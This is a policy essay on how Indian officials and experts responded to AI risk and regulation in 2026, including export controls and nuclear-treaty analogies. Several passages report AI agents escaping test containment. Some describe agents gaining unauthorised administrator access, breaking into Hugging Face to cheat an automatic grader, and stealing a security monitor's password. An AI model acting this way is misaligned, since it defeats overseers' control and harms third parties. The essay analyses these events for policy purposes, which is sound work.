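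India's chips will improve, so a threshold that affects only the leading companies in 2026 may affect Indian companies by 2030. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposes to review its thresholds every year and eventually base them on capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less computing. Capability thresholds would be safer, but they could cover a small Indian model that no compute threshold would catch. India would then want a say in how regulators measure capability and a way to appeal the results.

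Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the threshold would have to publish a safety framework and information about its riskier models, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic already does much of this, but a company with Krutrim's revenue would find it expensive. That is a good argument for keeping the exemption for small companies or for letting a public institute do the evaluation free of charge.

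### The case for open models

Many Indians would rather avoid dependence on the incumbents than negotiate with them, and the cheapest way is to use open models. After the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Sridhar Vembu of Zoho urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models from India and China. Business Today's *Sridhar Vembu urges India to build sovereign AI after US Anthropic curbs* (2026) reported that he saw no point in paying suppliers that did not want Indian customers.

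Vembu estimated that entering the frontier AI race would cost well over $100 billion, about eighty times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. He didn't want the government to spend even tens of billions on it. In *US curbs on Anthropic's hot AI models are a wake-up call*, published in the newspaper Mint, Venkatesan (2026) thought open alternatives could serve most purposes. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, instead proposed a sovereign AI fund of 50,000 crore rupees a year, about 24 times what the IndiaAI Mission spends in an average year.

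Open models can also help with security. Kaushal points out that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself when an OpenAI agent attacked it in July. Anthropic's safeguarded model would have sent much of that work to a weaker model, because a classifier can't reliably distinguish a defender from an attacker. He overstates the case when he says that attackers face no classifier, since those who use the same commercial models do. But an attacker can download an open model as easily as a defender can, which is also the main argument against releasing the most dangerous models.

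Vembu supports open models but has also taken that danger seriously. In 2023 he and two others, including Sharad Sharma of the iSPIRT Foundation, a think tank for the software industry, signed an open letter about it. They wrote that powerful AI could have "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and called this an existential question for every nation, according to Telematics Wire's *India*.

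Open models also reduce dependence less than they seem to. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its models, Indians could keep the ones they had downloaded, but these would soon be out of date and would still need foreign chips to run. Deshmukh and colleagues warn of "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while its users remain dependent on the company's infrastructure. They ask whether Indian startups will be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". India's payment system is a discouraging precedent, because Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it even though it runs on an open protocol.

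Safety rules would probably hurt India most if they restricted open models. A reporting rule takes some of the developer's time and money, but a rule against publishing weights would also take the model away from every user who can't afford the commercial version or can't get permission to buy it. India has good reason to accept such a rule only for models that tests show to be dangerous, such as those that give novices real help with a pathogen. Most of the uses Vembu and Venkatesan have in mind don't need a model like that.

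### Limits the leaders want for themselves

Defenders of the leading companies reply that these companies are asking for limits on their own work. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for duties on all frontier developers that go beyond those already in Californian and New York law. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also argued repeatedly that the rules should be easier on smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

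The companies have taken limited action as well as making statements. According to Business Standard, Altman said in September that he was willing to slow development and suggested that OpenAI might postpone its sale of shares because of safety concerns. Hindustan Times reported on 1 December that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model until January (*Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026).

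Such a delay costs money when rivals are close behind, so it is evidence of sincerity. But the evidence is weak, because the delay is short and Anthropic had completed its own share sale less than two weeks earlier. A longer pause that let competitors catch up would be far more convincing.

Even if a company is sincere about risk, it can still benefit from strict rules on itself if it is rich enough to pay for the evaluators and lawyers. The exemptions for small companies partly address this objection, but they do not help an Indian firm that outgrows them after its American rivals have had years of practice at complying.

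### Rationing by company and by passport

Indians who hold the weaker claim can also reply that companies and governments already restrict access to the most advanced AI. Lalitagauri Kulkarni describes recent restrictions in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations and only for defensive security work. In June the US government imposed export controls on two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. Anthropic suspended both models. Less than two weeks later, after it had strengthened its safeguards, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access.

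The order had a real safety concern behind it. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the US Treasury secretary that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. But the order came one day after Tata Consultancy Services announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Policy expert Prasanto Roy concluded that "American AI models are bound to American geopolitics".

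The order also shows that leading companies and leading states don't always want the same thing. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the company called the order disproportionate. Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses fear to win government protection doesn't explain why the government's fears cost Anthropic its foreign sales. The episode adds support for the weaker claim, but more as a claim about the United States than about its companies.

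Indian commentators disagreed about how much India had lost. The author Rajiv Malhotra warned of digital slavery to Western technology, while Pai called frontier models a massive bubble and defended India's IT companies, according to ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026). Yadav (2026), in *The Pioneer*'s *The fable lesson*, advised India to use its market as leverage rather than try to build everything itself. He cited a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. This heavy use gives India influence over companies that want its customers, but much less over an American government acting on national security grounds.

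If some models are too dangerous for general use, somebody has to decide who gets them. A vetting system could assess what an applicant does, how well it protects its computers and whether it has misused such tools before. An Indian hospital or bank could pass such a review. The June order instead restricted access by nationality, which excluded even an Indian company with a perfect security record.

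## How Indian officials and experts responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Indians who set catastrophic risk aside before 2026 often cited a lack of evidence. The committee behind the 2025 Guidelines wanted rules to be based on harms that had already happened. Within five months of the Delhi summit, Anthropic had built a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company without being told to. These events should have changed some minds if the doubts depended on evidence.

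### Claude Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A May policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, describes what caused the alarm. In tests, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Anthropic's engineers, some with no security training, could ask the model to find such a flaw in the evening and have a working attack by morning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, and the model completed 73 per cent of them.

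The Indian government responded within weeks. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reported on 24 April that the two ministers met the commercial banks and that Sitharaman called the threat from the latest AI model unprecedented. She told the banks to report suspicious activity immediately to CERT-In, the government team that responds to cyberattacks, and asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response. "We need something new, something far more versatile," she said after the meeting, according to Outlook Business.

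CERT-In followed on 26 April with an advisory it rated high-severity. It warned that frontier models could find flaws, write the code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). It told organisations to assume attackers could exploit any newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software within hours rather than weeks.

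The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks and the other firms it regulates until the end of June to test their systems with AI, list the gaps in their defences, and get their boards to approve a dated plan for closing them (Kawale and Panda 2026, *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*). On 5 June, while the banks were still looking for those gaps, the deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the Reserve Bank was fully prepared for threats of this kind (Free Press Journal, *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*). By July, several ministries were also working on a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector, with more than 50 recommendations (Free Press Journal, *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*).

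Ministers apparently did all this before anyone had used Mythos against an Indian bank. They relied on tests by Anthropic and a British institute, which met a lower standard of proof than the one in the Guidelines. So Indian officials will sometimes act early on a foreign company's warning. It probably helped that the danger was to banks, which the finance ministry already worries about, and that the Reserve Bank could order them to prepare. No Indian regulator has comparable authority over sellers of synthetic DNA, which may partly explain why warnings about AI and disease have led to so little.

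### Asking for the dangerous model

Rakshit Kumar (2026) reported in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* that by 29 April the government was also in talks with Washington and Anthropic to get Indian companies early access to Mythos. Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 companies, which were using it to repair software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Takshashila, all of these companies were American.

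Takshashila's researchers thought India had bargaining power. Multinationals run more than 2,100 technical and back-office centres there, many of them belonging to Glasswing members. An attack on an Indian city's electricity supply would also disrupt those offices, so the American companies had their own reasons to help. The researchers also proposed a small task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator to track AI models that could be used for attacks. They wanted it to include outside specialists because the government had too few people who understood frontier AI.

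They did not entirely trust Anthropic and suspected that it had restricted Mythos partly as "fear-based marketing", but they still wanted the model as early as possible. They found it particularly alarming that Mythos had got out of a sealed test environment and emailed a researcher, yet their main recommendations all deal with hackers rather than with models that escape.

In late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for flaws that Mythos might find, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was particularly keen to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software. The United States then imposed export controls in June. It let Indians use Claude Fable 5 again from 1 July, but restricted the more powerful Mythos 5 to the original members of Glasswing.

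S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that India could not wait. The ministry had begun testing critical code with other models, which he described as "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos" (Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). He does not seem to have explained how this was measured. Even if the figure is right, a defender who finds two-thirds of the flaws leaves the rest for an attacker with the better model. Krishnan also wanted government departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, which would help regardless of which model attackers had.

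The request for access is easy to defend, because a bank can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. It also shows that officials saw Mythos as a powerful tool whose danger depended on who used it. Someone mainly worried about losing control of such a model would be less eager to have more copies of it running.

By this time MeitY was reconsidering its opposition to an AI law. In December 2025 the government had told the upper house of Parliament that it did not need one law for all sectors. On 3 July 2026, on the sidelines of a cybersecurity conference, Krishnan said, "We may need to make a new law," and that the time for regulation "is getting right" (Rakesh Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). The same day he discussed three Chinese apps that people had misused to switch off electric rickshaws remotely. The government had asked Google and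 Apple to remove the apps from their stores.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

About two weeks later, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into some of its internal databases. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited weaknesses in the company's software and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own. In August, Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (2026) described to Indian readers how hundreds of agents in separate test runs had worked together.

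Indian officials seem to have said little in public about the incidents until September. The most detailed Indian response was an article by Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the Guidelines committee, and Jayat Joshi. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* appeared in The New Indian Express on 20 September 2026.

They traced the break-in to the model's training, when OpenAI was teaching copies of it to collaborate. The copies were stuck on an impossible problem and found they could leave notes for each other on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and OpenAI's staff noticed only when the server crashed. Later the company tested the model on nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved before. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face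 in around five days. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Some days later, agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters and got the password for the tool that was supposed to monitor security there.

Ravindran and Joshi thought the public argument was stuck between saying that the machines went rogue and saying that they did only what OpenAI had rewarded them for. They asked why OpenAI was running such capable agents inside such weak containment. Their technical reason was that developers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and in this case no other monitoring was left. They also gave a financial reason. Investors had paid for artificial general intelligence, a promise the two compared to offering people a star after lighting a fire, and the laboratories were under pressure to deliver it.

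The technical half of this account is very useful because it identifies something a company can fix. The financial half probably explains the hurry, though a government laboratory in no hurry could make the same mistake if it tested a model without monitoring it. Their account is also closer to the second explanation than they admit. By their own description, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly, which is roughly what one would expect from agents rewarded for good grades.

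They called for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory reporting of incidents. They wrote that India's Guidelines were thoughtful but that the country still lacked people "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

Independent inspectors would have had the best chance of catching the OpenAI agents, since OpenAI needed about two months and Hugging Face's disclosure to understand what had happened. But the inspectors would have had to be inside an American laboratory, where India can't send anyone without permission. Mandatory reporting would be easier to arrange, perhaps as a condition of selling AI in India, although a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. Tiered access would have helped least because the model was unreleased. It is more useful against criminals who want to use a model already on sale.

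The article is the clearest sign that the events of 2026 influenced a leading Indian sceptic. In December 2025 Ravindran had talked as if people would keep control of AI as long as they chose not to hand it over. Nine months later he described agents that had taken administrator access nobody had offered them. His committee had preferred voluntary measures for most risks, but he now wanted compulsory reporting. The change was partial, since the committee had already wanted mandatory safeguards against loss of control, and he still saw no clear route from AI to human extinction.

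The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that capable agents can escape their developers' control for weeks. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because the agents were trying to get a good grade, the damage was repairable and people eventually stopped them.

### "We are not at the frontier end of it"

In September, the heads of the leading American AI laboratories called for a slowdown. When journalists asked on 21 September whether India would do the same, MeitY sources replied that "the issue is coming up with frontier models", which India had never necessarily intended to build (Business Standard). They treated AI agents that exceed their instructions as a type of cyber incident, which organisations in India already have to report. MeitY was tightening the rules on how quickly organisations must report incidents and what their reports must include.

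The answer is reasonable for India's own research, because nobody would be safer if Sarvam stopped work on its models. But the sources avoided the more important question for India of whether it wants the United States and China to slow down. The Trump administration had opposed a halt, so endorsing one would have strained India's relations with the United States.

Four days earlier, Vaishnaw had said that because nuclear technology is physical, "the imagination of how to be safe is much easier" than it is for AI. Engineers can enclose a reactor in thick concrete and measure the radiation outside, but nobody has an equally dependable barrier for software that can copy itself and look for weaknesses in its container.

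This was a remarkable claim for an Indian minister to make, because it implies that AI is in one respect harder to make safe than nuclear power. But his conclusion was about "user safety", much as Chandrasekhar had talked about user harm in 2023. The phrase doesn't fit the summer's events very well, because Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's model when the agents broke in.

BRICS, the group of emerging economies that India chaired in 2026, issued a declaration from New Delhi the same month. MK of *The Pioneer* complained in his headline that the group had missed the laboratories' warning. The subject was not new to BRICS, which had discussed artificial general intelligence in its 2025 declaration. The omission is weak evidence of what India thought, because every member has to accept a BRICS text and diplomats usually settle most of it well before the leaders meet. But India was free to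 say more in its own name, and the MeitY sources' reply suggests that it did not want to.

### Regulate the model or its use?

Indian specialists disagreed about how to respond to the incidents. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator for frontier AI "with actual teeth" that could investigate incidents and delay releases (Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026). He would let low-risk applications continue under voluntary standards. He also wanted testing to account for Indian languages, accents, caste and religion, so he saw no need to choose between frontier safety and fairness.

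Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, replied that India mostly deploys other people's models. He would therefore keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules for companies that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system deployed in India caused widespread harm.

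His approach would spare startups a great deal of paperwork, but it would not cover a system trained and deployed abroad that causes harm in India. OpenAI's agents were neither trained by an Indian laboratory nor deployed in India, so if they had broken into a hospital in Pune instead of Hugging Face, India would have had no rule to apply to the company.

Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe agreed that India urgently needs to be able to test AI systems independently, and Ravindran and Joshi wanted much the same capacity. That is an argument for strengthening the IndiaAI Safety Institute, whether or not the government passes a law. The institute already has the mandate but probably lacks the money, staff and access to models.

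Analysts who spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA took a view closer to MeitY's. They considered wider adoption of AI, and managing its consequences, a more immediate concern for India than the existential threat (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, CNA, 1 October 2026). Ajay Kumar's column warning of extinction came out the same day, so the incidents had evidently not produced a consensus.

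### October: a promised law and a critical alert

When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation on 8 October, he said that safety was "the most important point". He focused mostly on deepfakes, which he called a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). He also mentioned cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and the need for new skills. He said the technology industry would have to be mainly responsible for dealing with these problems.

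A week later CERT-In issued another advisory, this one rated critical. AI agents had got into the live systems of several organisations, and none of the organisations had noticed, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Each found out only because the company that provided the model reviewed its own records and disclosed the access. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that the organisations were Indian.

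CERT-In distinguished between AI agents that had got out of AI companies' safety tests and agents run by criminals (Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026)). Both kinds had exploited old, well-known weaknesses. Experts took CERT-In's advisory mainly as a call for tighter security controls (Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026)). CERT-In's *Advisories* page also offers a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and a list of 15 basic controls for small businesses.

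This may be the most important Indian document of the year on loss of control, even though it is about cybersecurity. In it, a government agency put on record that AI systems had escaped from tests and entered other people's computers, which made it harder for Indians to dismiss the risk as speculative or a Western concern.

It also exposes a weakness in MeitY's plan to tighten incident reporting. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the victim doesn't know about the incident. Developers would also have to report incidents, and most of the relevant developers are foreign. Basic security is a better defence, and it works equally well against criminals and stray AI agents. But it will work less well as models get better at finding unknown vulnerabilities, which is why Mythos caused alarm in April.

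On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and now required a law, though he did not say what had changed his mind (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). He wanted human oversight of AI systems and their use, and he urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). He presumably counted India among them, since it comes third in Stanford's ranking.

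The government's other warnings that autumn were about threats to the financial system. Two days after Vaishnaw's speech, Prime Minister Modi opened a Reserve Bank data centre and cybersecurity institute near Bhubaneswar, and said that modern conflicts increasingly target economies and digital infrastructure (The Indian Awaaz, *PM Modi stresses need to shield banking system from cyber terrorism*, 2026). In November the home ministry's cybercrime centre warned that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial systems, steal funds and erase the evidence (Ranjan, *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, 2026).

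The consultation paper should have appeared by about 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY blamed advanced models for the delay, and also mentioned worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That announcement can't easily explain a deadline missed four weeks earlier, unless officials had been told privately in advance. MeitY may be rewriting the paper to deal with more dangerous models, or it may be using them as an excuse for being late.

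### How far officials moved

Officials changed their minds most about whether India needs a law. In December 2025 they saw no need for one, but ten months later the minister said the risks made one necessary. Mythos is more likely than the Hugging Face break-in to have first prompted the change, because Krishnan had raised the idea of a law two weeks before the break-in became public, though officials were also worried about deepfakes and remotely disabled rickshaws. The break-in and the October cases probably made them more certain.

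Indian officials also took cyberattacks far more seriously than before. CERT-In issued a high-severity warning in April about what models could do, and a critical one in October about what agents had done. The finance ministry and the Reserve Bank gave orders, set deadlines and asked for results, which no part of the government had done about catastrophic risk between 2023 and the Delhi summit. These measures were a response to one form of catastrophic risk, even if officials called them cybersecurity, because a long failure of the payment system would be a catastrophe for millions of Indians.

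CERT-In accepted that a loss of control had happened, and MeitY's sources accepted that organisations should report such incidents. But both treated an out-of-control agent like any other intruder. Their remedies apply to the computers it might enter, while a policy on loss of control would have to apply to the laboratory it came from. Vaishnaw's call for human oversight comes closer to such a policy, but the Guidelines had already recommended human oversight in 2025.

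No serving Indian official appears to have cited extinction as a reason for policy, before or after the incidents. Vaishnaw also did not include biological weapons among the dangers he listed in October, although India had acknowledged that danger in Seoul in 2024. Nothing that happened in 2026 had much to do with biology, so officials had little new reason to mention it. They responded to the incidents themselves and to the tests of Mythos, which showed what might happen next.

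The consultation paper will be better evidence of officials' thinking than any of these speeches. If MeitY proposes duties for developers during training and testing, or even a duty to tell CERT-In when an agent escapes, it will have accepted loss of control as a matter for legislation. If the paper is mostly about deepfakes and harm to users, officials probably see the incidents of 2026 as a more serious version of problems they already knew.

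## How far the nuclear experience explains Indian attitudes

One historical explanation for Indian attitudes to AI risk is that Indians discount arguments about catastrophic risk because they learned from the NPT that safety rules serve the powerful. This causal claim implies that Indian strategists would now take warnings about AI more seriously if the treaty had recognised India as a nuclear-weapon state in 1968.

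Nobody can rerun history, but if the explanation is right, four things should be true:

1. Officials who write about AI should mention the nuclear precedent, at least occasionally.
2. People with careers in nuclear policy or disarmament should be more sceptical of AI risk than technology specialists, because they know the history best.
3. Countries without India's grievance should be less suspicious.
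4. India should object to unequal restrictions and accept equal ones.

Someone who discounts AI risk may think the danger is small, or may accept the danger but distrust whoever offers to manage it. That distrust can also lead to doubt about the danger itself. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told American Republicans about a forecast of global warming and a way to deal with it. Of those given a free-market remedy, 55 per cent accepted the forecast, compared with 22 per cent of those given regulation. An Indian who expects the remedy for AI risk to be another NPT might come to doubt the risk in the same way.

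### Nuclear history in official texts

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* use the word "nuclear" twice. They list nuclear energy with biotechnology and electricity as dual-use technologies that are neither good nor bad in themselves, and they name nuclear plants among the infrastructure that needs protection. Neither passage concerns the NPT, export controls or unequal rules.

Narendra Modi also brought up nuclear power in his address to the Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. He called it the most powerful example of a technology that had shown both destructive force and a positive contribution (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). His point was that people decide what a technology does. He did not add that some countries had kept the benefits from others, as a prime minister thinking of the NPT easily could have. Ashwini Vaishnaw made a nuclear comparison that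 September to point out how much easier it is to contain a physical technology.

Vaishnaw had an even better opportunity to mention the Tarapur fuel or the cryogenic engines in March 2025, when he said at the Raisina Dialogue in Delhi that India needed its own language models because today's open models might not stay open. An audience of diplomats would have understood the reference, but the precedent he gave, according to Outlook Business' *What Is Open-Source Today May Not Remain So Tomorrow*, was OpenAI's move from open models to closed ones.

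Officials complain about the concentration of power. S. Krishnan of MeitY wrote in his foreword to the Guidelines that only a few global players had the computing, data and models. Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Constantino Xavier of the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, a Delhi think tank, detects a deeper concern in Delhi that others are using new technologies to freeze the geopolitical order. He may well be right, but this is his interpretation of what officials think.

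The nuclear precedent appears mainly in the work of foreign-policy writers such as Shyam Saran, C. Raja Mohan and Sundeep Waslekar. Founders who fear foreign control tend to talk about colonies instead. The clearest official exception is India's 2025 abstention on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, which Nichole Ballawar linked to India's position outside the NPT. But that vote was about nuclear weapons, so one would expect nuclear history to have played a part.

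Ministers have not mentioned the NPT in three years of speeches on AI. This is weak evidence that it doesn't shape official attitudes, because a host who wanted an American signature would be unlikely to bring up nuclear apartheid, and diplomats can follow a habit of thought without explaining it. Still, if the NPT were the main reason for those attitudes, one would expect ministers to have mentioned it.

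### People with nuclear careers worry more

The Indians who know nuclear diplomacy best are, if anything, more worried about AI than the technology specialists.

| Person | Background | View of the danger | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Saran | Diplomat who negotiated for the 2008 nuclear waiver | Takes loss of control seriously | Common rules without an NPT-style hierarchy |
| Sundeep Waslekar | Conflict mediation and nuclear risk reduction | Fears catastrophe and loss of control | A cap on computing that binds the leaders |
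| C. Raja Mohan | Columnist on foreign and nuclear policy | Thinks AI threatens a bigger catastrophe than nuclear weapons | Indian capability, built with American help |
| Bharat Karnad | Helped to draft India's nuclear doctrine | Dismissive of the talk about AI and nuclear weapons | Thermonuclear weapons before diplomacy |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Computer scientist | Sees no clean path to extinction | Independent checks and compulsory incident reports |
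| Amlan Mohanty | Technology policy | Sees no pressing need to regulate existential threats | Mostly voluntary measures |
| Sridhar Vembu | Software founder | Signed a 2023 letter calling powerful AI potentially catastrophic | Smaller open models |

Karnad fits the historical explanation, but the other three people with a nuclear background do not. Pankaj Saran and Ajay Kumar, who both held senior security posts, are also alarmed, although Kumar had also worked at MeitY. This is a tiny sample of people who chose to publish. Someone who has spent decades thinking about nuclear war may also find catastrophe easier to imagine.

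The membership of the Guidelines committee is better evidence because the government chose the members. The eleven people listed, including the convenor and the lead writer, came from IIT Madras, MeitY and its AI mission, the telecoms department, NITI Aayog, a law firm and a software think tank. None represented the external affairs ministry or the atomic energy establishment. So the official text, which gave frontier dangers much less attention than deepfakes, came from a group with little apparent connection to nuclear diplomacy. They may have absorbed the story of nuclear apartheid like other educated Indians of their generation, but it can't have been their professional experience.

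Nuclear history is easier to see in the remedies Indian strategists propose. Shyam Saran and Waslekar both fear a second NPT, and both designed rules to avoid one. Neither concluded that the danger was invented. This supports the narrower claim that nuclear experience makes Indian strategists suspicious of who would write the rules and benefit from them. It is only a tendency, since Raja Mohan concluded from the same history that India should work more closely with Washington.

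### Africa, Brazil and Pakistan

Nearly every African country belongs to the NPT. South Africa is the only one known to have built nuclear weapons, and it dismantled all six before joining the treaty in 1991. If Africans are suspicious of the AI safety debate, nuclear history is unlikely to be the reason.

Many of the concerns Indians have about AI can arise without India's experience of the NPT. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) express them in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They compare the expansion of American and Chinese technology companies in Africa to a "digital land grab", and fear that governments preoccupied with the technical side of safety will overlook social and economic harm. They also think Africa's colonial history gives it good reason to insist on sovereignty.

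But they want more work on AI safety. They say the risks from frontier models are universal, though unequal in their effects. They propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum on safety and security. They found that only 26.8 per cent of the countries measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. So resentment of outside powers can lead people to demand their own safety institutions.

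Two of these researchers, Cecil Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, had already treated a global AI catastrophe as plausible in work they co-wrote in 2023. But the researchers don't speak for African governments, which look more like India's. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, like India, signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial statement in Seoul.

Brazil used to share India's complaint, which makes it less useful for this comparison than it seems. It refused to join the NPT for thirty years, until 1998. In the early 1970s the Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro described the treaty as part of an attempt to freeze world power, which is very close to the concern that Xavier now finds in Delhi. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made a similar complaint about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2024, warning of an oligopoly of knowledge.

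Yet Brazilian legislators have been more willing to regulate AI than the Indian government. The Guidelines' survey of foreign rules describes a Brazilian bill that would sort AI systems by risk and impose duties on those who build and use them. Brazil's Senate passed it in December 2024, a year before the Indian government told Parliament that India needed no such law. A national law gives no foreign power an advantage, so a Brazilian could support it and still oppose an unequal treaty. But the case shows that a country can resent the nuclear order without becoming averse to safety rules in general.

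Pakistan is perhaps the most revealing comparison, because it shares India's nuclear grievance but has taken nearly the opposite position on autonomous weapons. Like India, it never joined the NPT, and it has more to resent because it never got a waiver. In 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In December 2023 India was one of a handful of countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on such weapons, even though the resolution did little more than ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Pakistan has a smaller economy and a weaker technology industry, and it probably expects to fall behind India in military AI, so a ban would suit it. Autonomous weapons are, however, only one part of the debate on AI risk.

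### Equal treaties, accepted and refused

India's acceptance of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it objects to unequal restrictions rather than to all restrictions. The convention allows no group of states to keep chemical weapons. Every member must declare and destroy its stocks and open its relevant chemical plants to international inspectors, and any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another.

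India signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, as soon as it opened, and ratified it in 1996. It had denied having chemical weapons, but in June 1997 it declared about 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent. It destroyed the last of this under foreign inspection in March 2009. India stayed in the treaty although the United States, its most powerful member, did not finish destroying its own stockpile until July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline.

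India has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and has long asked for a legally binding verification system that applies to everyone. Negotiations on such a system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. India has therefore asked for stricter international rules than the United States would accept on biological weapons, the weapons people most often mention in connection with AI.

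However, India has refused other treaties that bind all members alike, including the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, as India had demanded for decades, but India and the other nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. India said the talks belonged in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision.

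India seems to have accepted equal restrictions only on weapons it thought it could do without. By 1993, when it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had a nuclear option, and mustard gas was of little use against Pakistan or China. Equal terms were probably necessary for India to join, but they weren't sufficient.

An AI agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would apply the same tests and inspections to a laboratory in Bengaluru as to one in San Francisco. India could accept a rule against models that help people make pathogens, because it has no use for that ability. Persuading India to limit the general capability of its models would be harder, especially if officials thought that capability might one day have military value. Negotiators would also have to address supplier countries' export controls. The Australia Group kept its controls on chemicals even after the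 convention took effect, and India criticised them as discriminatory before it joined the group.

### Five other explanations

India's distance from the frontier explains a good deal by itself. MeitY's sources gave it as their reason for not pausing Indian research. Vaishnaw doubts that India needs the largest models, and said in the interview *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* that smaller ones could handle more than 90 per cent of uses at much lower cost. At the World Economic Forum he objected to the International Monetary Fund's description of India as a "second-tier" AI country and, according to Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India*, denied that strategic advantage goes only to the owners of the largest frontier models. A minister who believes this has little reason to focus on the dangers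 of those models, regardless of what happened in 1968. But Canada and Japan are also well behind the United States and China, and both set up safety institutes and signed the Seoul Declaration. Both are rich American allies, so being behind may matter mostly when a country is also poor.

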